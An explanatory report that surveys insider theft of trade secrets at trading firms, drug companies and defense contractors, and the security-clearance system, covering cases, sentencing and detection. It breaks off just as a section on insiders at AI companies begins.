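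Yihao Pu took secrets from two employers to trade for himself. In March 2010, the day before he resigned from a trading firm in New Jersey, he copied thousands of its files, according to *Computer Analyst Sentenced To Three Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois. He joined Citadel that May. Citadel gave staff access only to the secrets they needed, blocked external storage devices and discouraged written summaries of its models. But Pu needed alpha data for his work, and he took thousands of files of it despite these controls. The *Pu defense sentence memo* stressed that he had no access to Citadel's source code.

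In August 2011 an IT employee noticed an unusually large amount of data under Pu's user profile. Citadel confronted Pu the next day. He wiped hard drives and told a friend to dump them, and a diver later recovered six from a canal. Sahil Uppal, a colleague who had sent Pu three files and helped hide the evidence, received probation for obstruction of justice.

Zhengquan Zhang, a supervisor at the trading firm KCG Holdings, had much wider access, managing the source code of the firm's trading platform and algorithms. Prosecutors charged him with theft of trade secrets in April 2017, alleging that he had taken more than 3 million files over the previous year (SiliconANGLE, 2017). IBTimes UK's *Wall Street software engineer hacked colleagues* reports that he was caught only after getting into colleagues' email accounts. According to Dark Reading's *IT Engineer Stole Source Code to Verify Acquisition*,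 Zhang admitted installing malicious software but said he was trying to find out whether another company would buy KCG, in which case he might lose his job. Another firm agreed to buy KCG in April 2017, but Dark Reading pointed out that the rumor of a sale did not explain why he would need the source code.

| | Role and access | What he took | What exposed or helped prove it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
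| Aleynikov, Goldman Sachs | Programmer; all the trading system's code | More than 500,000 lines of code | Network logs | 97 months, reversed; later time served under state law |
| Agrawal, Société Générale | Trader; his own system's code, and another's by mistake | Thousands of printed pages | Printouts at his home; a Tower representative's recording of a meeting | 36 months |
| Pu, Citadel and an earlier employer | Engineer; alpha data at Citadel | Thousands of files from each firm | Unusual data under his user profile | 36 months, later halved |
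| Zhang, KCG | Supervisor; managed source code | Allegedly more than 3 million files | Reportedly, intrusion into colleagues' email | Charged in 2017; maximum of 10 years |

Judges have struggled to put a value on the harm. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses, but a firm still has its code after someone copies it. Agrawal's 36-month sentence was well below the guideline range of 63 to 78 months. The *Government's Sentencing Memorandum Concerning Defendant Yihao Pu* requested 87 to 108 months, but the judge gave Pu 36 after finding that he had intended to cause a loss of about $12 million, roughly what both employers had spent developing their systems.

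The appeals court vacated Pu's sentence in 2016. It found "no direct evidence" of how much he meant the firms to lose, according to Courthouse News. Pu had lost about $40,000 trading with the stolen data. A judge later halved his prison term, according to Law360's *Ex-Citadel Analyst's Prison Term Halved In Secrets Row*.

### Jane Street and the remembered strategy

In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium Management and two traders who had moved there that February, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood. Jane Street accused them of taking a trading strategy that the traders could carry in their heads. Lawyers revealed at an early hearing that the strategy involved options in India and had earned Jane Street about $1 billion in 2023. Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by about half in the month after the traders left, which it took as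 a sign that Millennium was also using the strategy.

Millennium and the traders denied taking trade secrets. They argued that the traders used general skill and knowledge of a market that other firms also traded in, and that Jane Street was trying to suppress competition. The two sides settled in December 2024 without disclosing the terms, so no court decided which parts of the strategy, if any, belonged to Jane Street.

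Only some of the relevant laws distinguish between copied files and remembered strategies. A prosecution under the National Stolen Property Act or New York's 1967 law fails without a physical object or copy. The New York Court of Appeals remarked that someone with a photographic memory who memorized Goldman's code would not make a tangible reproduction of it. Trade secret law protects the information itself, so it can cover a memorized strategy.

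Theft of a remembered strategy is much harder to prove than theft of copied code. Investigators could compare the software in Teza's account with Goldman's, line by line. Jane Street had to define its secret precisely enough to separate it from what any good options trader might know, then show that Millennium's trades came from it. A fall in Jane Street's profits would support its claim, but profits would also fall if a competitor had lawfully found the same opportunity independently.

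Jane Street's lawsuit also drew attention to the strategy. In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused the firm of manipulating Indian share indexes and temporarily barred it from the market. In its order, the regulator traced the inquiry back to press reports about the lawsuit. Jane Street denied the allegations.

### Timing, destination and discovery

People who steal trading secrets normally sell them or go to work for a company that will use them, according to Justia's *United States v. Pu* (2016). Aleynikov and Agrawal fit that pattern, and so does David Newman. He took more than 400,000 files from the Chicago firm WH Trading to compete with it through his own company, and received a year and a day in prison, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois announced. An engineer at CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, offered the code behind its trading platform to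 a Chinese exchange. He received four years' probation, though prosecutors wanted nearly five years in prison, Duroni (2015) reports in *Ex-CME Worker Dodges Prison Time For Trade Secrets Theft*.

Pu is the clearest exception, since he used the secrets himself. If the allegations are true, Jian Wu, the Two Sigma developer charged in 2025, did not need to take anything out of the firm to profit from its models.

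Copying often happens close to a resignation, but the gap varies. Aleynikov uploaded the code on his last day, and Pu copied his first employer's files the day before he resigned. A firm could catch both by checking what departing staff have recently copied. For Agrawal, the check would have to go back several months, because he did most of his printing between June and September and resigned in November. Newman's downloads were spread over five months. The check would not have caught Pu at Citadel or Zhang at KCG, because neither had resigned when his firm became suspicious.

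Goldman identified Aleynikov through logs and Citadel identified Pu through unusual data. Jane Street became suspicious partly because its profits were shrinking. That is a much weaker clue, but it may be the only one when someone leaves with a strategy memorized. A firm can notice a competitor sharing its profits only if it earns enough from the strategy and tracks those earnings closely enough.

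## How have secrets been taken from drug and biotechnology companies?

Drug companies publish far more about their products than trading firms do. To get a patent, a company has to describe its invention, and its scientists also write papers and give talks. But the published record usually leaves out failed experiments, the tests for each batch, and many of the adjustments that make a factory run reliably.

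| Secret | What a competitor can learn lawfully | What the secret adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished compound | Nothing until a patent application or paper appears | A candidate to test, or to patent first |
| Cell line | Which protein the cells make | A ready stock of cells that makes the protein in quantity |
| *Assays* (laboratory tests) | General methods | The exact steps, and the limits a batch must meet |
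| *Formulation* data (on the mixture that keeps a drug stable) | The ingredients on the label | Which mixtures failed, and how the drug breaks down in storage |
| Manufacturing process | Outlines in patents and papers | Working settings, filters and cleaning steps |

The manufacturing process matters most for *biologics*, which are large, complex molecules made by living cells. Chemists can usually work out the structure of a conventional drug from a tablet and find a way to make it. With a biologic, small changes in how a factory grows the cells or purifies the protein can change the product. A GlaxoSmithKline training slide quoted a scientist who described the raw material from the tanks as "something that looks like sewer sludge", which the company then had to make safe to inject.

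A *biosimilar* is a close copy of an approved biologic. Regulators offer it a shorter route to approval if its maker can show that the two are highly similar in purity, potency and other respects. The maker can buy the original drug and measure it, but has to develop many of the tests itself. Genentech (2018), a California biotechnology company, argued in a court motion that its test procedures and unpublished limits would save a biosimilar maker time, and that its factory procedures could bring approval forward by months or even years.

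### Genentech and JHL Biotech

Racho Jordanov and Rose Lin each worked at Genentech for more than 20 years before founding JHL Biotech in Taiwan. The company set out to make biosimilars of Genentech's cancer drugs Rituxan, Avastin and Herceptin, and of its cystic fibrosis drug Pulmozyme.

Their main source inside Genentech was Xanthe Lam, a principal scientist who had worked there since 1986. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) of the two founders, Lin recruited Lam through her husband, Allen. Allen was out of work in 2009 when Lin helped him get a consulting contract with her employer at the time, another Taiwanese company. Many of his tasks were beyond his expertise but within his wife's, and Lin soon began asking her for help.

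JHL used the same arrangement. Lin admitted secretly making Xanthe Lam head of formulation in January 2014 and paying her through her husband, according to the IRS's *Former CEO And COO Of JHL Biotech convicted of conspiracy* (2021). JHL's staff wrote to her at her husband's company email address and called her "Allen".

According to Genentech's motion, Xanthe Lam downloaded hundreds of the company's documents from a password-protected store and sorted them on her work laptop into folders with names such as "Rituxan_JHL". Genentech also says that she worked in JHL's laboratory in Taiwan in December 2013, though she had told the company she was on vacation. In February 2014 her husband asked for documents on managing raw materials, and the next day she downloaded eleven and emailed them to him from her personal account.

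Other former Genentech employees brought documents too, and Jordanov admitted tolerating it. JHL needed written operating procedures before Taiwan's regulator would certify its factory, and its employees produced 90 to 100 of these from Genentech's procedures. Prosecutors alleged that in some cases employees pasted JHL's logo over Genentech's. Copying an established test also made approval more likely. Allen Lam pointed out in an email to the founders that American and European regulators already knew and accepted the test he was sending.

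Genentech learned of the theft from an anonymous tip in October 2016, more than three years after Xanthe Lam began downloading its documents. The company's document store had logged her downloads, and the logs became useful evidence once investigators knew whom to look at.

The losses continued for a time after the investigation began. In July 2017 James Quach, whom Genentech had dismissed that April, visited Xanthe Lam's home three times and used her login to copy hundreds of manufacturing procedures. He then went to work at JHL's factory in Wuhan, China. Genentech said Quach and Lam both admitted the copying in interviews. The government had asked the company not to take public action that might compromise the criminal investigation, and the FBI did not search Lam's home until September. Quach pleaded not guilty to computer-crime charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former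 Genentech Employees Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018).

The Lams pleaded guilty in July 2021 to conspiring to steal trade secrets, among other offenses. JHL had cooperated for nearly three years and reached an agreement that spared it from prosecution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Genentech Principal Scientist And Her Husband Convicted Of Crimes*. The Lams each received six months in prison and a fine of more than $10,000, Fierce Pharma's *In trade secrets case, ex-Genentech staffer and husband get 6-month prison sentences* reports.

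Jordanov and Lin pleaded guilty that August to conspiracy to commit trade secret theft and wire fraud. Each was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to Big Molecule Watch's *JHL Biotech Co-Founders Sentenced to Jail for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2022). They had defrauded Sanofi, the French drug company, which paid JHL about $101 million for shares and product rights without knowing about the stolen documents.

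### GlaxoSmithKline and Renopharma

While Yu Xue was a senior research scientist at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in Pennsylvania, she founded a company in China called Renopharma with Tao Li, Yan Mei and others. She sent them about 200 GSK documents, some containing trade secrets, according to the appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Yu Xue*, published by FindLaw.

Xue usually emailed documents from her work account to her personal account and then to her partners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* in the GSK case. She also allegedly used a portable drive. Lucy Xi, another GSK scientist, sent documents to her husband, Mei.

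Xue helped lead a GSK project on an antibody against HER3, a protein that some cancer cells carry in excess. But the documents also covered about a dozen products in development, including some she did not work on, and GSK's platforms, its standard procedures for developing whole classes of drugs. Several of the documents were training presentations. An introductory lecture on purification, for example, allegedly contained diagrams, specific instructions and GSK's operating costs. For a start-up, an overview like that may be more useful than detailed results on one antibody, because it applies to whatever the company decides to make.

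The group knew the material was risky to handle. Prosecutors quoted a 2012 exchange in which Xue told Li to remove a mention of Philadelphia from a marketing document they planned to use at a conference, because many GSK employees would be there. One Renopharma document carried the warning "Be careful, GSK data."

The FBI arrested Xue and her associates in January 2016 and seized email accounts that held the GSK data. By then Renopharma had not made a profit or sold any product based on the data.

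Renopharma had received support from the Chinese government, which Li put at almost two million yuan (about $300,000), but prosecutors charged commercial theft of trade secrets rather than economic espionage. A state grant to a company does not prove that the people running it stole secrets to benefit the state.

Xue and Li each pleaded guilty in 2018 to one count of conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Xi later pleaded guilty too, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth Defendant Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets from GlaxoSmithKline*. In 2022 a jury convicted Xue's brother Gongda, a scientist at a Swiss institute affiliated with Novartis. He and Xue had sent each other their employers' cancer research, according to the department's *Swiss Scientist Convicted by Federal Jury of Conspiracy to Steal Trade Secrets*. Mei was then a fugitive living in China.

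### What is an unfinished drug worth?

Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Xue and seven for Li. Xue got eight months and Li got the 59 days he had already served. Most of the difference came from a disagreement over how much GSK had lost.

The federal sentencing guidelines increase recommended prison time the most for losses above $550 million. In the GSK case, the government's economist estimated the loss at more than $1 billion, while the defense said it was zero. The government's estimate would have led to a recommendation of life imprisonment, although the plea agreements capped the sentences.

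In *United States v. Xue* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2020), everyone agreed that GSK had suffered no actual monetary loss, so the dispute was about *intended* loss, the financial harm that the defendants purposely sought to inflict. Prosecutors presented evidence of what the information had cost to develop and what it might sell for. The judge ruled that neither amount showed what Xue and Li had meant GSK to lose, and set the intended loss at $0. The judge acknowledged that this might seem "discomforting" for such a serious offense.

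The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling in August 2022. It followed another appeals court's reasoning in the case of Yihao Pu, the Citadel engineer. It also rejected the government's argument that losing exclusive control of a secret counts as a loss under the guidelines. That harm is real, but the guidelines count only harm that is readily measurable in money. The court left room for a different result when thieves use the secrets to compete, because a judge could then infer that they meant to take the victim's sales.

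The $0 figure therefore doesn't mean that GSK's documents were worthless. But the judge also found that the defense had rebutted the government's valuation, so prosecutors would have had trouble proving a higher figure even if they had proved intent. Prosecutors later cited Renopharma's own projection that it could be worth $10 billion, but the judge had already dismissed the financial statements the company showed investors as puffery.

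An experimental drug is hard to value because its price depends heavily on whether it will work. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of reaching the market, where it would earn $3 billion, and the remaining trials will cost $150 million. Its expected value is $300 million minus $150 million, or $150 million. If the chance is actually 5%, the expected value is zero. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an antibody that nobody has tested in patients.

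GSK could continue its research after a theft, so its loss would depend on whether Renopharma could finish a competing drug and take sales from GSK. Even a correct value for the drug would not measure that loss. Neither would the development cost, because a company can spend just as much on a drug that fails. GSK typically spent more than $1 billion on each biologic, according to the indictment.

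The Genentech secrets were easier to value because they concerned drugs already on the market. Prosecutors estimated that Genentech had spent at least $120 million on the technical development of the four drugs, excluding early research and clinical trials. They could put an even firmer figure on the harm to Sanofi because it had paid money to JHL.

Sentences in trade secret cases don't correspond closely to these amounts. A former General Electric engineer received a 24-month sentence in a case with $1.4 million in restitution, according to Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities*. GSK received no compensation and had to pay its own legal costs of nearly $400,000, Chemistry World reported.

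### Pfizer and Eli Lilly

Xue and Xanthe Lam stayed in their jobs for years while they passed on documents, so a check on departing employees would have come far too late. Such a check is better suited to the conduct Pfizer alleged in November 2021, when it sued Chun Xiao Li, a statistician who had a job offer from the biotechnology company Xencor. Pfizer accused Li of copying more than 12,000 files, including some on its COVID-19 vaccine, to a personal online account and other devices. It also alleged that she gave its investigators a decoy laptop. The file count alone doesn't establish how many of the files were secret or whether a competitor could use them.

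Prosecutors can also misjudge which information is secret. In 2013 they charged two former Eli Lilly scientists, Guoqing Cao and Shuyu Li, with passing trade secrets to a Chinese drug company. Lilly valued the information at more than $55 million, and a prosecutor called the men traitors in court. Prosecutors later replaced the trade secret charges with wire fraud, then dropped the whole case in December 2014, saying only that this was in the interests of justice. By then the two men had faced charges for more than a year and had spent some of that time in custody.

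The dismissal suggests that a company's valuation is weak evidence of a crime, though it does not prove that everything they sent was public. Drug researchers routinely discuss published work with outsiders, and a document marked "confidential" may consist mostly of material from patents and textbooks. Checking each document against the published record before making an arrest would protect innocent scientists and strengthen the remaining cases.

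The GSK case also raised the question of how much of the material was secret. A defense expert testified that much of it was available in textbooks or GSK's own patent applications. Xue told the court that the patents she had sent were public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). The newspaper described her guilty plea as a significant win for the Justice Department after embarrassing setbacks in cases against Chinese American scientists. The plea established that she had conspired to steal some trade secrets, but not how much of the material was secret.

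### From stolen data to a sale

A drug company takes longer to profit from stolen secrets than a trading firm, which can use stolen code as soon as its system is running. The drug company must first build or hire a factory, test its product and get a regulator's approval. JHL, founded in 2012, was still getting permission for clinical trials in October 2018, even though Genentech's documents had saved it time. The FBI was therefore able to investigate, and Genentech to sue, before any of the four biosimilars could take Genentech's sales.

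In March 2019, federal judge William Alsup barred JHL from selling any product made with the Genentech secrets covered by the lawsuit. Big Molecule Watch's *Court Enters Preliminary Injunction Against JHL In Biosimilar Trade Secrets Case* (2019) reports that the order let JHL keep working toward approval but prohibited it from showing the secrets to a regulator without the court's permission. Genentech had to post a $50 million bond for the order to take effect. JHL also had to report whether its methods matched Genentech's. Regulated companies must write down their methods, so a court has records to compare.

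The companies settled that August. JHL agreed to destroy its cell lines and stop work on all four drugs, abandoning about six years of development. Its market value, which had once reached about $916 million, collapsed after the lawsuit.

Regulators offer little protection against theft. They check whether a drug is safe and a factory is well run, and a factory using good stolen procedures can pass. Taiwan's regulator certified JHL's factory while the company was relying on copies of Genentech's procedures. It is also harder to stop a company from using stolen general know-how than from selling a copied drug. A court can forbid the sale of a Rituxan biosimilar, but it may never learn that a company used GSK's purification methods to make something else.

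Thieves can make money before a drug is approved. Prosecutors alleged that Jordanov received more than $30 million in pay, shares and benefits from JHL, and Lin more than $22 million. Investors were paying for the chance of a future drug, and the stolen documents made that drug seem closer.

A lawsuit also works only against a company a court can reach. JHL argued that the California court had no jurisdiction over a Taiwanese business. Alsup let the case proceed, writing that JHL's attempt to deny involvement "strains credulity", according to The Center for Biosimilars' *Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction in Biosimilar Trade Secret Case*. JHL had executives in California, American investors and a French partner with much to lose. A company that raised its money and sold its drugs entirely in a country unwilling to enforce American judgments would be much harder to stop.

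## Why did security clearances not stop spying by defense engineers?

The US government tries to decide in advance whom to trust with defense secrets, because a contractor can't sue a foreign government that has the design of an engine or an antenna the way a drug company can sue a rival that uses its stolen secrets. It does this by granting *security clearances*, official decisions that a person is eligible to see classified information. The engineers Dongfan "Greg" Chung, Chi Mak and Noshir Gowadia all held clearances during their careers and were later imprisoned for helping China.

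### How companies and their staff get cleared

A company can get a clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a particular contract that requires classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then looks at who owns and controls the company, including any foreign investors. The company must also appoint a security officer, and its senior managers need their own clearances.

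An employer must request a clearance for an employee, who then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol and the handling of protected information.

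An employee who passes this test must also sign a binding promise of secrecy and need the particular information for work before seeing a file. Herbig (2017) explains these requirements in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, written for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center on personnel security.

Clearance holders have to report foreign travel, close foreign contacts, arrests and serious money trouble. Since 2016, cleared contractors have also had to run an insider threat program. They must put a senior official in charge, train staff to recognize warning signs, monitor the use of classified networks, and combine information that the personnel, security and computer departments would otherwise hold separately.

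Much of the clearance system depends on people reporting themselves or their colleagues. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer with a top secret clearance, was working as a contractor at a military headquarters in Hawaii when he began an affair with a Chinese graduate student. The rules required him to disclose the relationship. According to Herbig, he changed her name on the forms to a masculine one, and he later gave her classified information.

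Colleagues are often reluctant to report each other. The main finding of PERSEREC's *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) was that underreporting is the norm, however serious the behavior, according to a summary in ClearanceJobs' *DoD Underreporting Adverse Information is an Issue*.

### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with a secret clearance every ten years and people with a top secret clearance every five, according to Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Between investigations, it relied largely on what they reported. An official quoted in Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* said that people forgot to report foreign travel, arrests and lawsuits over money.

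These intervals were long compared with most spying careers. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), another PERSEREC study, examined 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material. Among the 79 whose length of activity before arrest was known, 32 had been active for two years or less and 68 for ten years or less. Someone with a secret clearance could therefore start spying and get caught before a reinvestigation came due.

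*Continuous vetting* replaces periodic investigations with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. A worrying record produces an alert, which an investigator follows up. Some alerts come from the FBI's Rap Back service, which reports new arrests of enrolled people. After a pilot, DCSA began extending Rap Back to the wider contractor workforce in February 2026 (DCSA, 2026).

The Defense Department has enrolled all of its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people including contractors, in continuous vetting. In May 2026, DCSA announced that contractors' staff would no longer need periodic reinvestigations, Jones reports in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*. At the end of June, it ended periodic reinvestigations across the government, with a few exceptions.

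The new system is still incomplete. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials that oversees federal vetting, reported that 78% of the people due for continuous vetting were enrolled by mid-2026. The figure was only 54% for people in *public trust* jobs, which are sensitive but don't involve classified information. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) rates progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

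Investigators also have to deal with the alerts. DCSA's stock of unfinished investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later. *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026) attributes the growth to an influx of alerts. When an alert waits months in a queue, continuous vetting saves less time than it was supposed to.

### Chung, Mak and Gowadia

Chung, a Chinese-born engineer with a secret clearance, joined Rockwell in 1973 and worked on the space shuttle. He stayed when Boeing bought Rockwell's space and defense business in 1996, retired in 2002, and returned as a contractor from 2003 to 2006. By 1979, people in China's aviation industry were sending him lists of technical questions. He reported in one letter that he had sent 24 manuals on the B-1 bomber. He also traveled to China several times to lecture.

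Federal agents searched Chung's house in 2006 and found about 250,000 pages of documents from Boeing, Rockwell and other contractors, some of them in a crawl space. In 2009 a judge convicted him of economic espionage, the first such case to go to trial. The secrets concerned an antenna for the shuttle and the fueling system of the Delta IV rocket. His sentence was 15 years and 8 months.

Chung doesn't seem to have been angry with his employer. Jaros and colleagues list him under divided loyalty and note that he was proud of how much money he had saved Boeing. After his arrest, he said he had wanted to help China and never to hurt the United States. His feelings about China may not have changed much after he joined Rockwell, but he gained an opportunity to act on them when the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the year of the earliest known letters.

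The FBI found Chung through its investigation of Mak, an electrical engineer at Power Paragon in California. Mak worked on quiet electric propulsion for Navy ships. Agents started watching him in 2004 and recovered torn-up lists of military technologies from his trash. They arrested him in October 2005 and stopped his brother and sister-in-law at the Los Angeles airport as they were leaving for China with an encrypted disk.

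The files on the disk were under export control but not classified. A jury convicted Mak in 2007 of conspiring to break export laws and of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and he received a prison sentence of 24 years and 5 months. Prosecutors portrayed him as a long-term agent who had come to the United States to get into the defense industry. Investigators said he admitted to passing information since 1983. If they were right, he had already been spying for 13 years when the government gave him a secret clearance in 1996.

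Gowadia was best known for his work on the B-2 stealth bomber's engine exhaust, which has to be hard for heat-seeking missiles to detect. He worked for Northrop from 1968 to 1986, then as a contractor on other classified projects until the government ended his clearance in 1997. Between 2003 and 2005 he made six trips to China and designed an exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile there. China paid him at least $110,000, and he used money from the work to pay the mortgage on a house in Maui. A jury convicted him in 2010, and a judge sentenced him to 32 years.

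He also sought customers other than China. Court documents show that he contacted several countries and passed or tried to pass information to them. Herbig found six countries named in the documents.

By then Gowadia had no clearance to review. Taking it away had stopped him from learning new secrets, but he still remembered the ones he had learned. Continuous vetting has the same gap, because it covers people who currently hold clearances or sensitive jobs.

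It might not have exposed Chung or Mak much sooner either. Neither was conspicuously rich or in trouble with the police, and record checks don't detect a letter from an aviation official or a box of papers under the house. Chung's travel to China was probably the best clue. All three men were under arrest or investigation years before contractors had to run insider threat programs, so their cases are evidence about the old system and only indirectly about the present one.

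### Williams and Gong

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes *exploits*, programs that use a flaw in software to break into a device. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits, which Trenchant was supposed to sell only to the US government and selected allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

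Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Williams sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises to customers including the Russian government. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the deals were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer an estimated $35 million.

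Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury items, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, CyberScoop reports.

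Chenguang Gong worked only briefly in 2023 for a research and development company in Malibu, California, but copied more than 3,600 of its files to personal storage devices. The files included blueprints for space-based infrared sensors that detect missile launches and for sensors that help fighter planes detect and evade heat-seeking missiles. Agents later found some of the files on devices at his temporary home, according to Local News Matters.

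Gong's motive is harder to establish. Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese-born engineer pleads guilty to stealing US trade secrets* (2025) reports that while working for American technology companies, he had applied to Chinese government "talent programs", which recruit people with useful expertise from abroad. But he had also accepted a job with a competitor of the Malibu company before copying about half of the files. ClearanceJobs' *How One Engineer Fed U.S. Military Tech to China* (2025) describes his crime as theft for the benefit of a foreign government, although he pleaded guilty only to the commercial charge, theft of trade secrets.

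His plea agreement put the intended loss at more than $3.5 million. The court sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California.

| | Access | Known period of spying or theft | Material | Likely motive | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung | Rockwell and Boeing, 1973–2006, with a short break | From 1979 or earlier to 2006 | Space shuttle, rocket and aircraft documents | Wish to help China | 15 years 8 months |
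| Mak | Power Paragon; clearance from 1996 | Allegedly from 1983 to 2005 | Naval propulsion files | Loyalty to China, according to prosecutors | 24 years 5 months |
| Gowadia | Northrop and later contracts, 1968–1997 | 2003–2005 for China | Stealth exhaust design | Money | 32 years |
| Williams | Trenchant, until 2025 | 2022–2025 | At least eight exploits or components | Money | 7 years 3 months |
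| Gong | Malibu company, 2023 | Weeks in 2023 | More than 3,600 files | Unclear | 3 years 10 months |

The two recent cases are weaker evidence about clearances than the older ones. Trenchant belonged to a cleared contractor, but a company's clearance doesn't mean that all its employees have one. Prosecutors charged both men with stealing trade secrets, and didn't have to prove that anything was classified. A contractor's employees can see a lot of valuable information without a clearance.

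### When did the spies turn?

Five cases are too few to show when people usually start spying. PERSEREC's studies cover many more, though most of their subjects were not contractor engineers. Of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues, more than half were in the armed forces when they started, and only 12 worked for federal contractors.

The study found no evidence that 74 of the 83 had chosen a career or job in order to steal. Herbig found a similar pattern in her study of 209 Americans, of whom 186 committed what she calls *classic espionage*, usually passing secrets to a foreign government. When they began, 134 of the 186 held a clearance. Another ten used what they had learned under an earlier clearance, and 20 relied on an accomplice who had access.

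Most of the spies volunteered rather than being talked into it by a foreign agent. In the smaller study, 47 people volunteered and 24 responded to an approach, with some counted in both groups. Herbig found that 59% of those who began after 1989 were volunteers. An investigator looking for foreign agents among applicants would therefore miss most future spies, who have no contact with a foreign service when they apply and may not have thought of contacting one.

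Twenty of the 83 spied partly because of a setback at work, such as a demotion or a lost clearance. A background check at hiring could not have predicted such a setback. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, was unhappy with the retirement terms the company offered him in 1989. He took classified documents on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programs with him, and later tried to sell them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000.

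The evidence on debt is mixed. Jaros and colleagues found that money was the most common motive but concluded that it came from greed rather than debt, because only 21 of the 83 (25%) showed any of the financial problems listed in the guidelines. Herbig found reports of debt trouble before the spying began for 68 of the 209 (33%), almost twice as many as for greed. The two percentages are not very different, and neither study had a comparison group of honest clearance holders, many of whom also have debts.

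Motives have shifted over the decades. Herbig recorded each person's only or main motive, and grouped people by when they began:

| Began spying | Money | Divided loyalty | Disgruntlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 44% | 22% | 17% |
| 1980–1989 | 63% | 18% | 7% |
| 1990–2015 | 37% | 35% | 15% |

Herbig attributes the rise in divided loyalty partly to easier travel and communication, and to more people with foreign ties holding sensitive jobs. But part of the rise comes from how she counted, because the latest group includes more people convicted of offenses that naturally involve ties to another country, such as acting as a foreign agent or breaking export laws.

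The usual explanation is mostly right: people are vetted once, but their loyalties, debts and grievances change later. It fits Charlton very well. It fits Chung less well, because his attachment to China may have predated his clearance, and it doesn't fit Mak at all if he was already spying before he got his. Foreign ties are also a poor way to identify spies, since many loyal engineers have relatives abroad.

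### The people who never got in

Lists of convicted spies leave out anyone whom the clearance process rejected or scared off, so they can't show whether, or how often, vetting prevented a case like Chung's.

Glenn Duffie Shriver is a rare example of a recruit who failed to get through screening. Chinese intelligence officers befriended him in Shanghai after college and paid him a total of $70,000 while he tried to get a US government job with access to secrets. He failed the State Department's exam twice, then applied to the CIA's clandestine service and lied on his application about his foreign contacts and a trip to China. Agents arrested him in June 2010, after his final interviews and before he had seen any classified documents, and he received four years in prison. Herbig thinks the CIA probably saw through his lies well before his arrest.

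Checks on existing staff have also worked at least once. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, which started the investigation that led to his arrest a year later. However, most contractor employees never take a polygraph, and both of these successes were at an intelligence agency that vets its people more strictly than a shipbuilder or aircraft company does.

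PERSEREC's own figures may also show an effect of screening. Only 12 of the 83 offenders had shown signs of an alcohol problem listed in the guidelines, and only 12 of a drug problem. These numbers could be low because vetting had already kept out most people with such problems, including some who would have sold secrets to pay for drink or drugs, though they could also mean that asking about drugs is of little use to investigators.

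Deterrence is even harder to measure. Someone who knows that investigators will look at their bank records and interview their neighbors may never apply, and an employee who has signed a secrecy agreement knows that prosecutors can use it in court. Known spies are rare. Jaros and colleagues found 83 convictions in about 32 years, while the Defense Department alone now has 3.6 million clearance holders. This doesn't show that clearances deter spying, because most people wouldn't sell secrets even without a clearance system, and the count leaves out undetected spies. Proposals to vet AI researchers in the same way have this problem too, because nobody knows how much the vetting has reduced spying.

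Better evidence may be slow to arrive. The government closed PERSEREC on October 1, 2024, according to OPA's *Personnel Security*. The case data in the two PERSEREC studies end in 2015 and 2017, before continuous vetting covered the whole cleared workforce.

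## What have insiders done at AI companies so far?

The public record of insiders at frontier AI labs covers only a few years and a handful of people. In the best-established case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. Most of the other court cases are still undecided. In other incidents, people with limited permission to use a model leaked it or used it for unauthorized purposes.

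### Linwei Ding and Google

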